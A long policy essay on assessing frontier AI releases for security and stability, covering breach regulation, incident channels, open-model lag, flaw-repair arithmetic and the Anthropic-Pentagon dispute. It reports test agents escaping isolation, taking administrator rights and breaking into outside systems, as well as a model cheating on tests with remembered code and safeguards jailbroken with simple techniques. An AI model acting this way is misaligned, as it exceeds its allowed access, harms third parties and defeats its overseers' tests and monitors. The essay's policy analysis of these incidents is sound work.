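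He also promised a regulator that would oversee security controls throughout development and deployment, test models independently and impose penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The important change is that the regulator would cover development, because both breaches happened during internal tests. But OpenAI is American, so an Australian regulator might struggle to inspect its research systems without cooperation from the company or the US government. Australia's main leverage would be over OpenAI's business in the country.

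OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The government would also need a better way to receive reports, since this one sat in an inbox for a day and a half and then took another week to reach the officials responsible for AI.

It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a secondhand account, the breach broke no current law, and federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. The difficulty is probably intent, since no person told the agent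 to break in. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts, which would shift attention to the company's precautions.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September, the day after Australia disclosed the breach, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

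Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But according to Arab48, the White House document did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would justify using it. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced these details, any result from the November talks or any use of the channel.

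Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like Australia's would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold seems better for avoiding a mistaken accusation, because a harmless intrusion into a sensitive network can still look like spying. But it would produce more reports, and each might reveal a weakness to a rival.

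Triolo adds that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Even then, the channel could carry only what developers had discovered. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese system on 19 June and OpenAI had not noticed until 12 August, Washington could not have warned Beijing until almost eight weeks after the intrusion.

### When an assessment would have to take place

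In June, American officials were reviewing GPT-5.6 and deciding which customers could use it. On 26 June, the day its limited preview began, the agents in OpenAI's internal test gained their administrator rights. Those agents ran on a separate research model of comparable scale, which no outside review covered.

| Checkpoint | Which breach it could have prevented | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Both, if it led to better isolation and monitoring | Delay to many harmless experiments; little evidence to assess |
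| At a warning during training | Both, if the late-May warning had halted other agents' runs too | Computing power for monitoring; pauses for false alarms |
| Before internal deployment | Possibly neither, unless the rule also covered training and tests | Delay to the developer's own research |
| Before a risky test | Both, if it covered ordinary research tasks as well as hacking tests | Later test results; more secure computing |
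| Before restarting after an incident | Hugging Face only | Days or weeks of lost testing |
| Before public release | Neither | Delay to customers and sales |

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, but an assessor can ask what the developer is training it for. OpenAI was training the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits contributed to the attack. Even so, an assessor might well have approved the plan, because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

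The assessment would have helped most if it had required monitoring. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates in hindsight that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.

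A full government review before every training run would be too slow. If a developer made ten runs a year, one after another, 30-day reviews before each would take 300 days in total. A regulator could instead approve a class of runs with the same purpose, tools and isolation, and require a new assessment when any of these changed.

Assessing a test before it runs involves a trade-off between safety and the value of the results, which reviewers need to judge a release. OpenAI found that running the model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on its infrastructure over 100 times less likely during ExploitGym. But a test with those protections might underestimate what an attacker could do after removing them. Stronger isolation preserves the value of the test, but it costs more and makes some tasks harder to run. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would cost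 much less. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board during the attack.

OpenAI missed its least disruptive chance to stop the test when the alert came on 27 June. Stopping then would have meant losing about a week of results, since the outage of 4 July interrupted testing anyway. Instead, OpenAI later paused training on its newest models and held back its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would also delay harmless runs, and OpenAI has not published how often it expects false alarms.

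Better computer security might have prevented both breaches without any analysis of foreign governments, so developers could object that the incidents have little to do with international stability. But a developer whose agents can reach the internet also needs to know whom to contact in each country if an agent enters a government system, and who in its own government can vouch for the explanation. It can settle both questions before training starts, with little effort. The analysis of how armed forces might use the model has to wait until testers know what the model can do.

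## What the cases say an assessment should contain

The table compares the laws, decisions and proposals described so far.

| Case | Trigger | Author | Effects covered | Power over the decision | Publicity | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms control statements, 1975–94 | A request to Congress for weapons money | Executive agencies | Arms control policy and negotiations | Congress could refuse the money | Secret, with shortened public versions | Hardly ever changed a decision |
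| OpenAI's study, 2026 | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI | Relations between states, for AI in general | None | Public | A list of questions |
| EU AI Act | Sale of a highly capable general model | The developer | Large-scale harm, including some to governance | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | The full report goes only to the AI Office | No breach announced by October 2026 |
| China's standard | A public service that can shape opinion | The company or an outside tester | Content, individual rights and the political order | The state manages the registries | Public rules, unpublished scores | Little public evidence |
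| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Cyberattacks and the needs of defenders | Anthropic decided | Many test results published | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; slow repairs to open-source software |
| Limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A jailbreak report; GPT-5.6's cyber abilities | Commerce Department and White House | Cyber misuse, including by foreign military intelligence | An export order to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI | No government evaluation published | Limits ended within three weeks |
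| US voluntary review | A classified threshold, if the developer takes part | The NSA and other agencies | Advanced cyber capabilities | None under the order | Secret framework | Unknown |
| American AI Security Act | First release or a substantial change | The NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Release generally depends on the NSA's recommendations | None reported | Not yet law |
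| OpenAI's agent breaches, 2026 | Discovery of a breach | OpenAI, with a partial outside check | What the agents did | OpenAI could pause its own work | Technical report published | Pauses in training; new monitoring |

In most of these cases, the assessment's author either wanted the project to go ahead or had its own use for the product. None of the published documents seems to contain a forecast of a rival government's response that anyone could check later. OpenAI's study has the broadest analysis but binds nobody, while the Commerce Department took two models offline for reasons it has never fully explained.

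The cases differ most in when assessment starts and whether it continues. European developers must assess a model throughout its life, whereas the American voluntary review happens once, shortly before release. The European approach is better suited to the 2026 breaches, because OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during tests.

Some features are worth copying even from systems that worked badly. China gives every company the same pass marks. The European Code requires developers to state what would invalidate their reasons for proceeding. The first draft of the American arms control law would have required a discussion of alternatives and a second opinion from ACDA, but Congress dropped both, and the law later failed.

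### The list of contents

An assessment that drew on all these cases would have ten parts. The reliability ratings are rough judgements.

| Part | Question | Evidence available today | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and access plan | What can the model do, and who gets it when? | Capability evaluations; the developer's customer list | Fairly good, under test conditions |
| Baseline | What will others soon be able to do anyway? | Estimates of how far other models lag | Moderate, within a few months |
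| Governance | Does the release weaken a government, or give it or a company too much power? | Past elections, known government customers, expert opinion | Weak |
| Military balance | Which armed forces gain, by how much and how soon? | Contracts, usage records, experience with similar products | Weak to moderate |
| Crisis and arms-race stability | Would anyone gain by striking first or feel pressed to build up? | Simple models, interviews, secret intelligence | Weak |
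| Reactions | What will rivals and allies do? | Past reactions, consultation, secret intelligence | Moderate for allies, weak for rivals |
| Alternatives | Would delay, staged release or stronger safeguards work better? | Repair rates and the results of earlier restrictions | Moderate for cyber, weak elsewhere |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | What would show that the assessment was wrong, and what happens then? | Server records and incident reports | Good on the developer's servers, poor for downloaded weights |
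| Dissent | Who disagrees, and why? | Signed objections from people who saw the evidence | Depends on their access and protection |
| Classified and public versions | What can outsiders check? | A comparison of both versions by cleared reviewers | Untested for AI |

### The system, the access plan and the baseline

Capability tests are the strongest evidence an assessor has, but they can mislead. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers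 told it not to.

A high score on a test that uses public code may overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. An assessor should ask for some tests on private code and a check on how the model reached its answers. The access plan should list the types of customer and their countries, the date of each stage of release, and any government agency that gets the model before other users.

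The best evidence for the baseline is how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber, but judged its overall abilities closer to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

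Other estimates are similar. Barry bases his figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on cyber, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

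An average lag is a poor guide to how soon others will match an unusually large advance. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so one might have expected open models to take about a year to catch up. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after 129 days. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test of building attacks against part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic, which sells competing models, ran this comparison, but it had no obvious reason to overstate a competitor's abilities.

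GLM-5.3 did not catch up with closed models on everything. It completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 eight months earlier. An assessor should therefore estimate the baseline separately for each important ability. For cyber, an estimated lag of four to eight months seems reasonable.

### Governance and the military balance

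An assessment needs to cover both dangers to the government, as China's standard does, and dangers from concentrated power, as the European Code partly does. It should list the police forces, security services and election bodies likely to use the model, and determine whether a government would come to depend on one company for essential work.

Evidence about the results is weak, as the argument over the Slovak audio clip shows. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts, who disagreed about how likely and how severe such effects would be. They also link governance to international crises. If AI-generated falsehoods erode trust in official information, then after a large cyberattack a government may struggle to calm public demands to blame a particular state. An assessor could look for early signs of this in surveys of public trust, although many other things affect trust.

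A developer's intentions are poor evidence of how its system will affect the military balance. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, opposes their use in combat, but Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces have used its drones on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. An assessment should therefore give little weight to terms of service that forbid military use unless the developer can enforce them.

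Contracts and usage records are better evidence, at least while the model stays on the developer's servers. But armed forces may prefer open models. AISI notes that users can run these privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on a version that the maker cannot change. An assessor should name the armed forces most likely to benefit and give a low and a high estimate for each. A single total for "the military" would not show that a gain for one state may be a loss for another.

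### Stability and the reactions of other states

To assess crisis stability, the assessor mainly needs to judge whether a lead could look so decisive that a rival would attack rather than wait. That depends on which systems the model threatens. A model that finds flaws in office software is less alarming than one that might disable early-warning radars or nuclear command networks, even if both score equally well on a general cyber test. Government experts would have to judge this, because the developer should not have detailed knowledge of those networks.

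Arms-race effects are easier to observe but hard to attribute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released a model it had specifically trained to find software flaws. Z.ai may have been responding to Mythos Preview, or it may have been planning the model anyway, so an assessor who had predicted a response could not conclude from the release alone that the prediction was right.

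Z.ai also showed some restraint, delaying publication of the weights by two weeks and first giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. But the published model's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. A forecast of a rival's reaction should therefore cover how the rival releases its model as well as how capable the model is.

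Allies are easier to predict, partly because officials can ask them. After the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5, developers and businesses began to doubt the reliability of American AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Consulting allies for a few days before the order might have revealed this concern. It might also have led to a leak of the plan, so an assessor handling an urgent threat may have to rely on past reactions instead.

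### Alternatives, monitoring and withdrawal

A release decision usually involves more options than yes or no. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators who are not satisfied with a model could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. An assessment should compare these options with delay and staged release, using the same baseline and period for each. Belfield would also have developers assess the risks before a large training run, when they can still change the plan easily.

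One alternative is to accept that the capability will spread and focus on defence. An essay in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. Open models lag only a short time behind the frontier, which supports this argument, though defenders can still use the few months that a restriction gives them. An assessment that recommends delay should specify what defenders will do in that time and who will pay for the work.

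The assessment should also list conditions that would lead the developer or the government to reconsider the release. For a model that finds software flaws, for example, the arrival of an equally capable open model would be a reason to end a restriction. A partner using the model for attacks, or evidence that repairs are much slower than expected, might be a reason to tighten it. For each condition, the assessment should name the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision.

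The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). A shutdown under the House "kill switch" bill would cut off hospitals and banks that use the model for defence, so the assessment should include a plan for keeping their access to it. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the assessor has to be more certain before they are released.

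### Dissent and the two versions

Under the American voluntary review, the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise able to catch the NSA's errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers, so they would be a better check on a company than on the military.

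People with different interests should be able to object: a technical tester, a diplomat, a member of the developer's safety staff and someone who represents defenders outside the chosen group. Each could write a one-page dissent, which would go to the decision-maker unedited. A dissent shows which assumptions are in dispute, though it is not evidence that the majority is wrong. It also gives later reviewers something to compare with what actually happened.

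Some findings have to stay secret, including lists of unrepaired flaws and intelligence about a rival's networks. The public version could still contain the decision, the criteria for choosing partners, the baseline estimate and the conditions for withdrawal. It could be short and still have substance, since the American statement on the air-launched cruise missile contains a serious argument about crisis stability in about a page.

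Officials who publish their finding that a model gives their country a large military lead may provoke the reaction they are trying to predict, but if they publish nothing, rivals may assume something worse. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the possible effects without naming targets, and to have reviewers with security clearances confirm that the secret version of the assessment does not contradict the public one.

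### The national security safety case

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes linking the assessment to later incidents. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer would write a national security case, a safety case about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case.

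In Ortega's example, a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically trained person who is not a cyber expert to intercept communications within critical infrastructure. After release, the developer discovers someone using the model for help with such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack has not succeeded. The agency can coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

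Ortega borrows the idea of reporting near misses from other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment system had been out of service for eight hours, though nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. He thinks his definition is easier to apply than the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Staff on call at an AI company may not know what is plausible at a water plant, but they can check an event against a list of claims.

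The proposal has some gaps. A developer could reduce its reporting duties by making few claims, so Ortega suggests the agency check that each case includes broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, and how the scheme would apply to open models. He designed the scheme for publicly released models, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though he notes that developers could write similar cases for models used internally.

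An agency could fill the gap on evidence by setting a number. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure of a claim, and then something happens that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The developer's confidence should fall to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 69 per cent

The agency could require a report whenever confidence falls by more than, say, ten percentage points. The numbers would be rough, but staff would at least have to decide how surprising the event was.

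For strategic effects, the format suits claims about observable things. "No open model will match this one within 120 days" is a good claim because a test can show that it has failed. "Every flaw the partners find goes to the software's maker" is also a good claim if an auditor can see the records. If either claim fails, officials have a clear reason to reopen the decision.

It works much less well for claims about what other governments believe. Suppose the case states that the release will not make a rival fear a disarming attack. If the rival then holds a military exercise, that might weaken the claim slightly, or it might be unrelated because the rival planned the exercise a year earlier. The developer would probably never see better evidence, and a 24-hour deadline makes little sense for an arms build-up that takes years. Officials should review such claims on fixed dates, perhaps every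 three months, using intelligence that the developer lacks.

A safety case is an argument that a risk is acceptable, so it also assumes some agreement about what counts as harm. A government may want a release to shift the military balance in its favour, and whether that is acceptable is a political decision that an engineer's argument cannot settle. The national security case therefore works best as one part of the assessment, used to record its testable assumptions.

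### A worked example of restricted access

The figures in this example are invented. A new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. The developer can release the model to everyone immediately or give it only to partners that one state chooses for the first 90 days.

With an immediate release, attackers can start looking for all 1,000 flaws. After 90 days of restricted access, 1,000 × 0.5³ = 125 remain. If rivals match the model after 120 days, they find about 63. If nobody had used the model for defence, the rivals would have found all 1,000 unrepaired. Early use by defenders therefore matters as much as keeping the model from attackers.

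These counts leave out how long attackers can use each flaw. A flaw-day is one day in which outside attackers can use such a model to look for one unrepaired flaw. Immediate release produces about 43,300 flaw-days, and a 90-day restriction reduces that to about 5,400. The first 30 days of restriction prevent about 21,600 flaw-days, but extending the restriction from day 90 to day 120 would prevent only about 2,700 more. Restricting the model after day 120 would not help keep the capability from rivals.

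The restriction prevents about 37,900 flaw-days of exposure to outside attackers. While repairs continue during those 90 days, about 420 flaws remain unrepaired on an average day. Only one state's partners, and any government agency that sees their findings, can use them, and a rival has to guess whether that state's intelligence services are doing so.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

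| Assumption changed | Flaws left after 90 days | Flaws left when rivals match the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 63 (day 120) |
| Makers repair half every 60 days | 354 | 250 (day 120) |
| Makers repair half every 200 days | 732 | 660 (day 120) |
| Repairs take effect 30 days late | 250 | 125 (day 120) |
| 200 flaws never get repaired | 300 | 250 (day 120) |
| An intelligence agency keeps 50 flaws secret | 169 | 109 (day 120) |
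| Rivals match the model sooner | 125 | 354 (day 45) |
| Rivals match the model later | 125 | 4 (day 240) |

The 120-day assumption is at the short end of the four-to-eight-month range for open models, and close to the 129 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The assumption that makers repair half the flaws every 30 days is more optimistic. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 flaws in Anthropic's estimate. If Anthropic had reported them all on 7 April, repairing half would take about 200 days at that rate. It probably reported many of them later, so the true time would be shorter, but 30 days still looks fast for volunteers. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest that a well-staffed company can work that fast.

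Repairs can take effect late if a government has sole access to the model before any partner can start work. An earlier draft of the American order allowed 90 days for this, instead of the final 30, according to Tom's Hardware. Even after a repair is published, users stay exposed until they install it, and the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

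The assessor's advice should depend mainly on how quickly flaws are repaired. If repairs are fast, a restriction of 60 to 90 days prevents most of the exposure. If they are slow, the same restriction gives the partners exclusive access to the model for just as long but leaves nearly three-quarters of the flaws unrepaired. In that case, paying for more maintainers would do more good than extending the restriction. Z.ai's two-week delay would have left about 720 of the 1,000 flaws unrepaired even at the fast rate.

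The 50 secret flaws make up only 5 per cent of the original total but almost half of those left when rivals catch up. A binding rule that partners and agencies must report every flaw to the software's maker would reduce the remaining exposure and give the rival less reason for alarm. Intelligence services would object to giving up useful flaws, and the rival might not believe that the rule was being followed. Admitting some software maintainers from neutral countries as partners could make the rule more credible, but it would also carry some risk of a leak.

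### Whether anyone can forecast strategic effects

A sceptic could reply that repair rates are easy to predict but nobody can predict what a foreign government will do, and there is good evidence for this view. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. Their accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years ahead.

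Later results are more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues took part in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Their volunteers became more accurate when they were trained in probability and worked in teams, and the best forecasters mostly stayed good from year to year. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The analysts distinguished well between what would and would not happen, and were more often too cautious than too confident.

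The questions in these studies were mostly narrower than those in a security and stability assessment. The tournament's questions had clear answers and fixed deadlines, usually within about a year. "Will this release weaken crisis stability?" has no deadline or clear answer, but an assessor can draw narrower questions from it that have both, such as whether a rival will announce a comparable model by a given date or restrict the sale of its own models. Predictions also need precise wording. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws were "likely to increase" over the following months. The warning was sensible, but nobody can score it because it lacks a probability, a date and a way of counting attacks.

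Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. If a rival raises its military budget afterward, a forecast of the increase was right, but the release may not have caused it. Assessors can therefore learn much more from experience about how well they predict events than about how well they predict the effects of a release. A long record of successful forecasts about model announcements would also be weak evidence that the same people could foresee a rare crisis.

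The reply is that officials have to decide anyway, and that a release without an assessment rests on forecasts that nobody has written down. Scenarios can show whether a decision depends on the uncertain part. In the worked example, suppose officials regard a serious military crisis as being as bad as 10 million flaw-days. The 90-day restriction prevents 37,900 flaw-days, so it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of such a crisis by more than

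37,900 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Forecasters probably cannot reliably tell an increase of 0.3 points from one of 0.5, so this calculation cannot settle a close case. But it shows that even a very small effect on the risk of war could outweigh the gain in cybersecurity. That is a good reason to take low-cost precautions, such as the rule on reporting flaws, without waiting for a precise forecast.

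There seems to be less evidence that scenarios improve decisions than there is that training improves forecasts. Officials can also choose scenarios to suit a decision they have already made. Recording probabilities and dissents before the release makes this harder, because later reviewers can see what the assessment left out. It also lets each new assessment start from a record of past errors, which the American arms control statements never had.

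## Which assumptions about actors hold for AI developers

An assessment has to predict how developers, governments and rivals will behave, which requires assumptions about them. Scholars developed most of these assumptions to describe other actors. Deterrence theory is about states, and usually treats each one as a single decision-maker that weighs costs and wants to survive. Arms control theory also assumes that a state can keep an agreement and that others can find out if it doesn't. Impact assessment assumes that a company or agency knows its own project, reports on it honestly and needs permission from someone who can refuse.

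Even states fit these descriptions only roughly. The National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) treats deterrence as a way of influencing people in a political setting, which gives more weight to motives that analysts often mention and then ignore. Canadians, for instance, do not worry about an American invasion, although American forces are far stronger. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, adds that leaders consider whether a war that went badly would cause unrest at home. HCSS's *Dancing In The Dark* (2023) also points out that when no attack follows a threat, the reason is hard to establish.

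Developers therefore don't have to fit the assumptions perfectly. What matters is whether an assessor who relied on an assumption would make serious mistakes.

### The actor makes one decision

Treating a company as a single actor causes few errors when the question is whether it will release a model, because a chief executive can stop a product quickly. For example, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer after the June export order.

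Treating a developer as a single actor causes more errors when something goes wrong inside the company. Some staff at OpenAI had noticed its agents' strange behaviour weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but days after the attack the company still did not know that its own agents were responsible. If a foreign ministry had asked OpenAI at that point, the company might well have given a sincere but false denial.

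Employees also act independently of their employers. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over safety. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

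Employees can change a company's policy without formal power over it because their skills are scarce. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on how this works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

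The assumption holds for release decisions but not for what a company knows about its own research. An assessment should therefore name who can stop training, who can stop a test and who can stop a release, since these may be three different people. Whoever signs the assessment should also confirm that the heads of the research teams have reported any unexplained behaviour up to a stated date.

### It weighs costs and wants to survive

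A threat works only on someone with something to lose. Developers have a great deal to lose, but they do not always put revenue first, so officials cannot reliably predict their behaviour from revenue alone. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It did not give in, even though it told a court that the resulting dispute could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

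Companies also have a weaker desire to survive than states do. If a developer goes bankrupt, its staff can find other jobs and a competitor can buy its models. Bankruptcy also limits how much the developer can lose, however much harm the developer does to others.

An invented example shows the effect. A company worth $100 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is

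0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The company gains $4 billion on average from the release, while society as a whole loses $15 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Executives may care about the damage for other reasons, and many say they do. But Amodei himself warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

Anthropic now also has public shareholders, having raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in a share sale that was the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already noted the tension between calling for slower progress and preparing to sell shares. Shareholders may press for growth, but a more valuable company also has more to lose from a disaster, and it is too early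 to know which effect will be stronger.

The assumption that actors respond to potential losses also holds in part, since developers respond mainly to losses they would bear themselves. An assessment should estimate the developer's losses separately from everyone else's, and nobody should treat a company's willingness to release a system as evidence that the risk is small.

### It answers to a state

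The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of this assumption. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, he also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company posed an urgent danger.

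The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the designation in March under two laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
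| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin wrote that the record justifying the government's actions was "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (reported in Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

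The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two things weighed with the court: Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought the law did require this.

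Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier might refuse in battle is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work, as Hegseth did in February.

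On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

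Ten months of pressure have not changed Anthropic's terms. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on television that the terms still ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. It is unclear whether that use broke the terms.

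The US government did not behave as a single actor either. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because foreign military intelligence services might use them, while the Pentagon was treating the company as an unreliable supplier. Developers can also influence the government. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, helps lead Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. A judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque" (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*).

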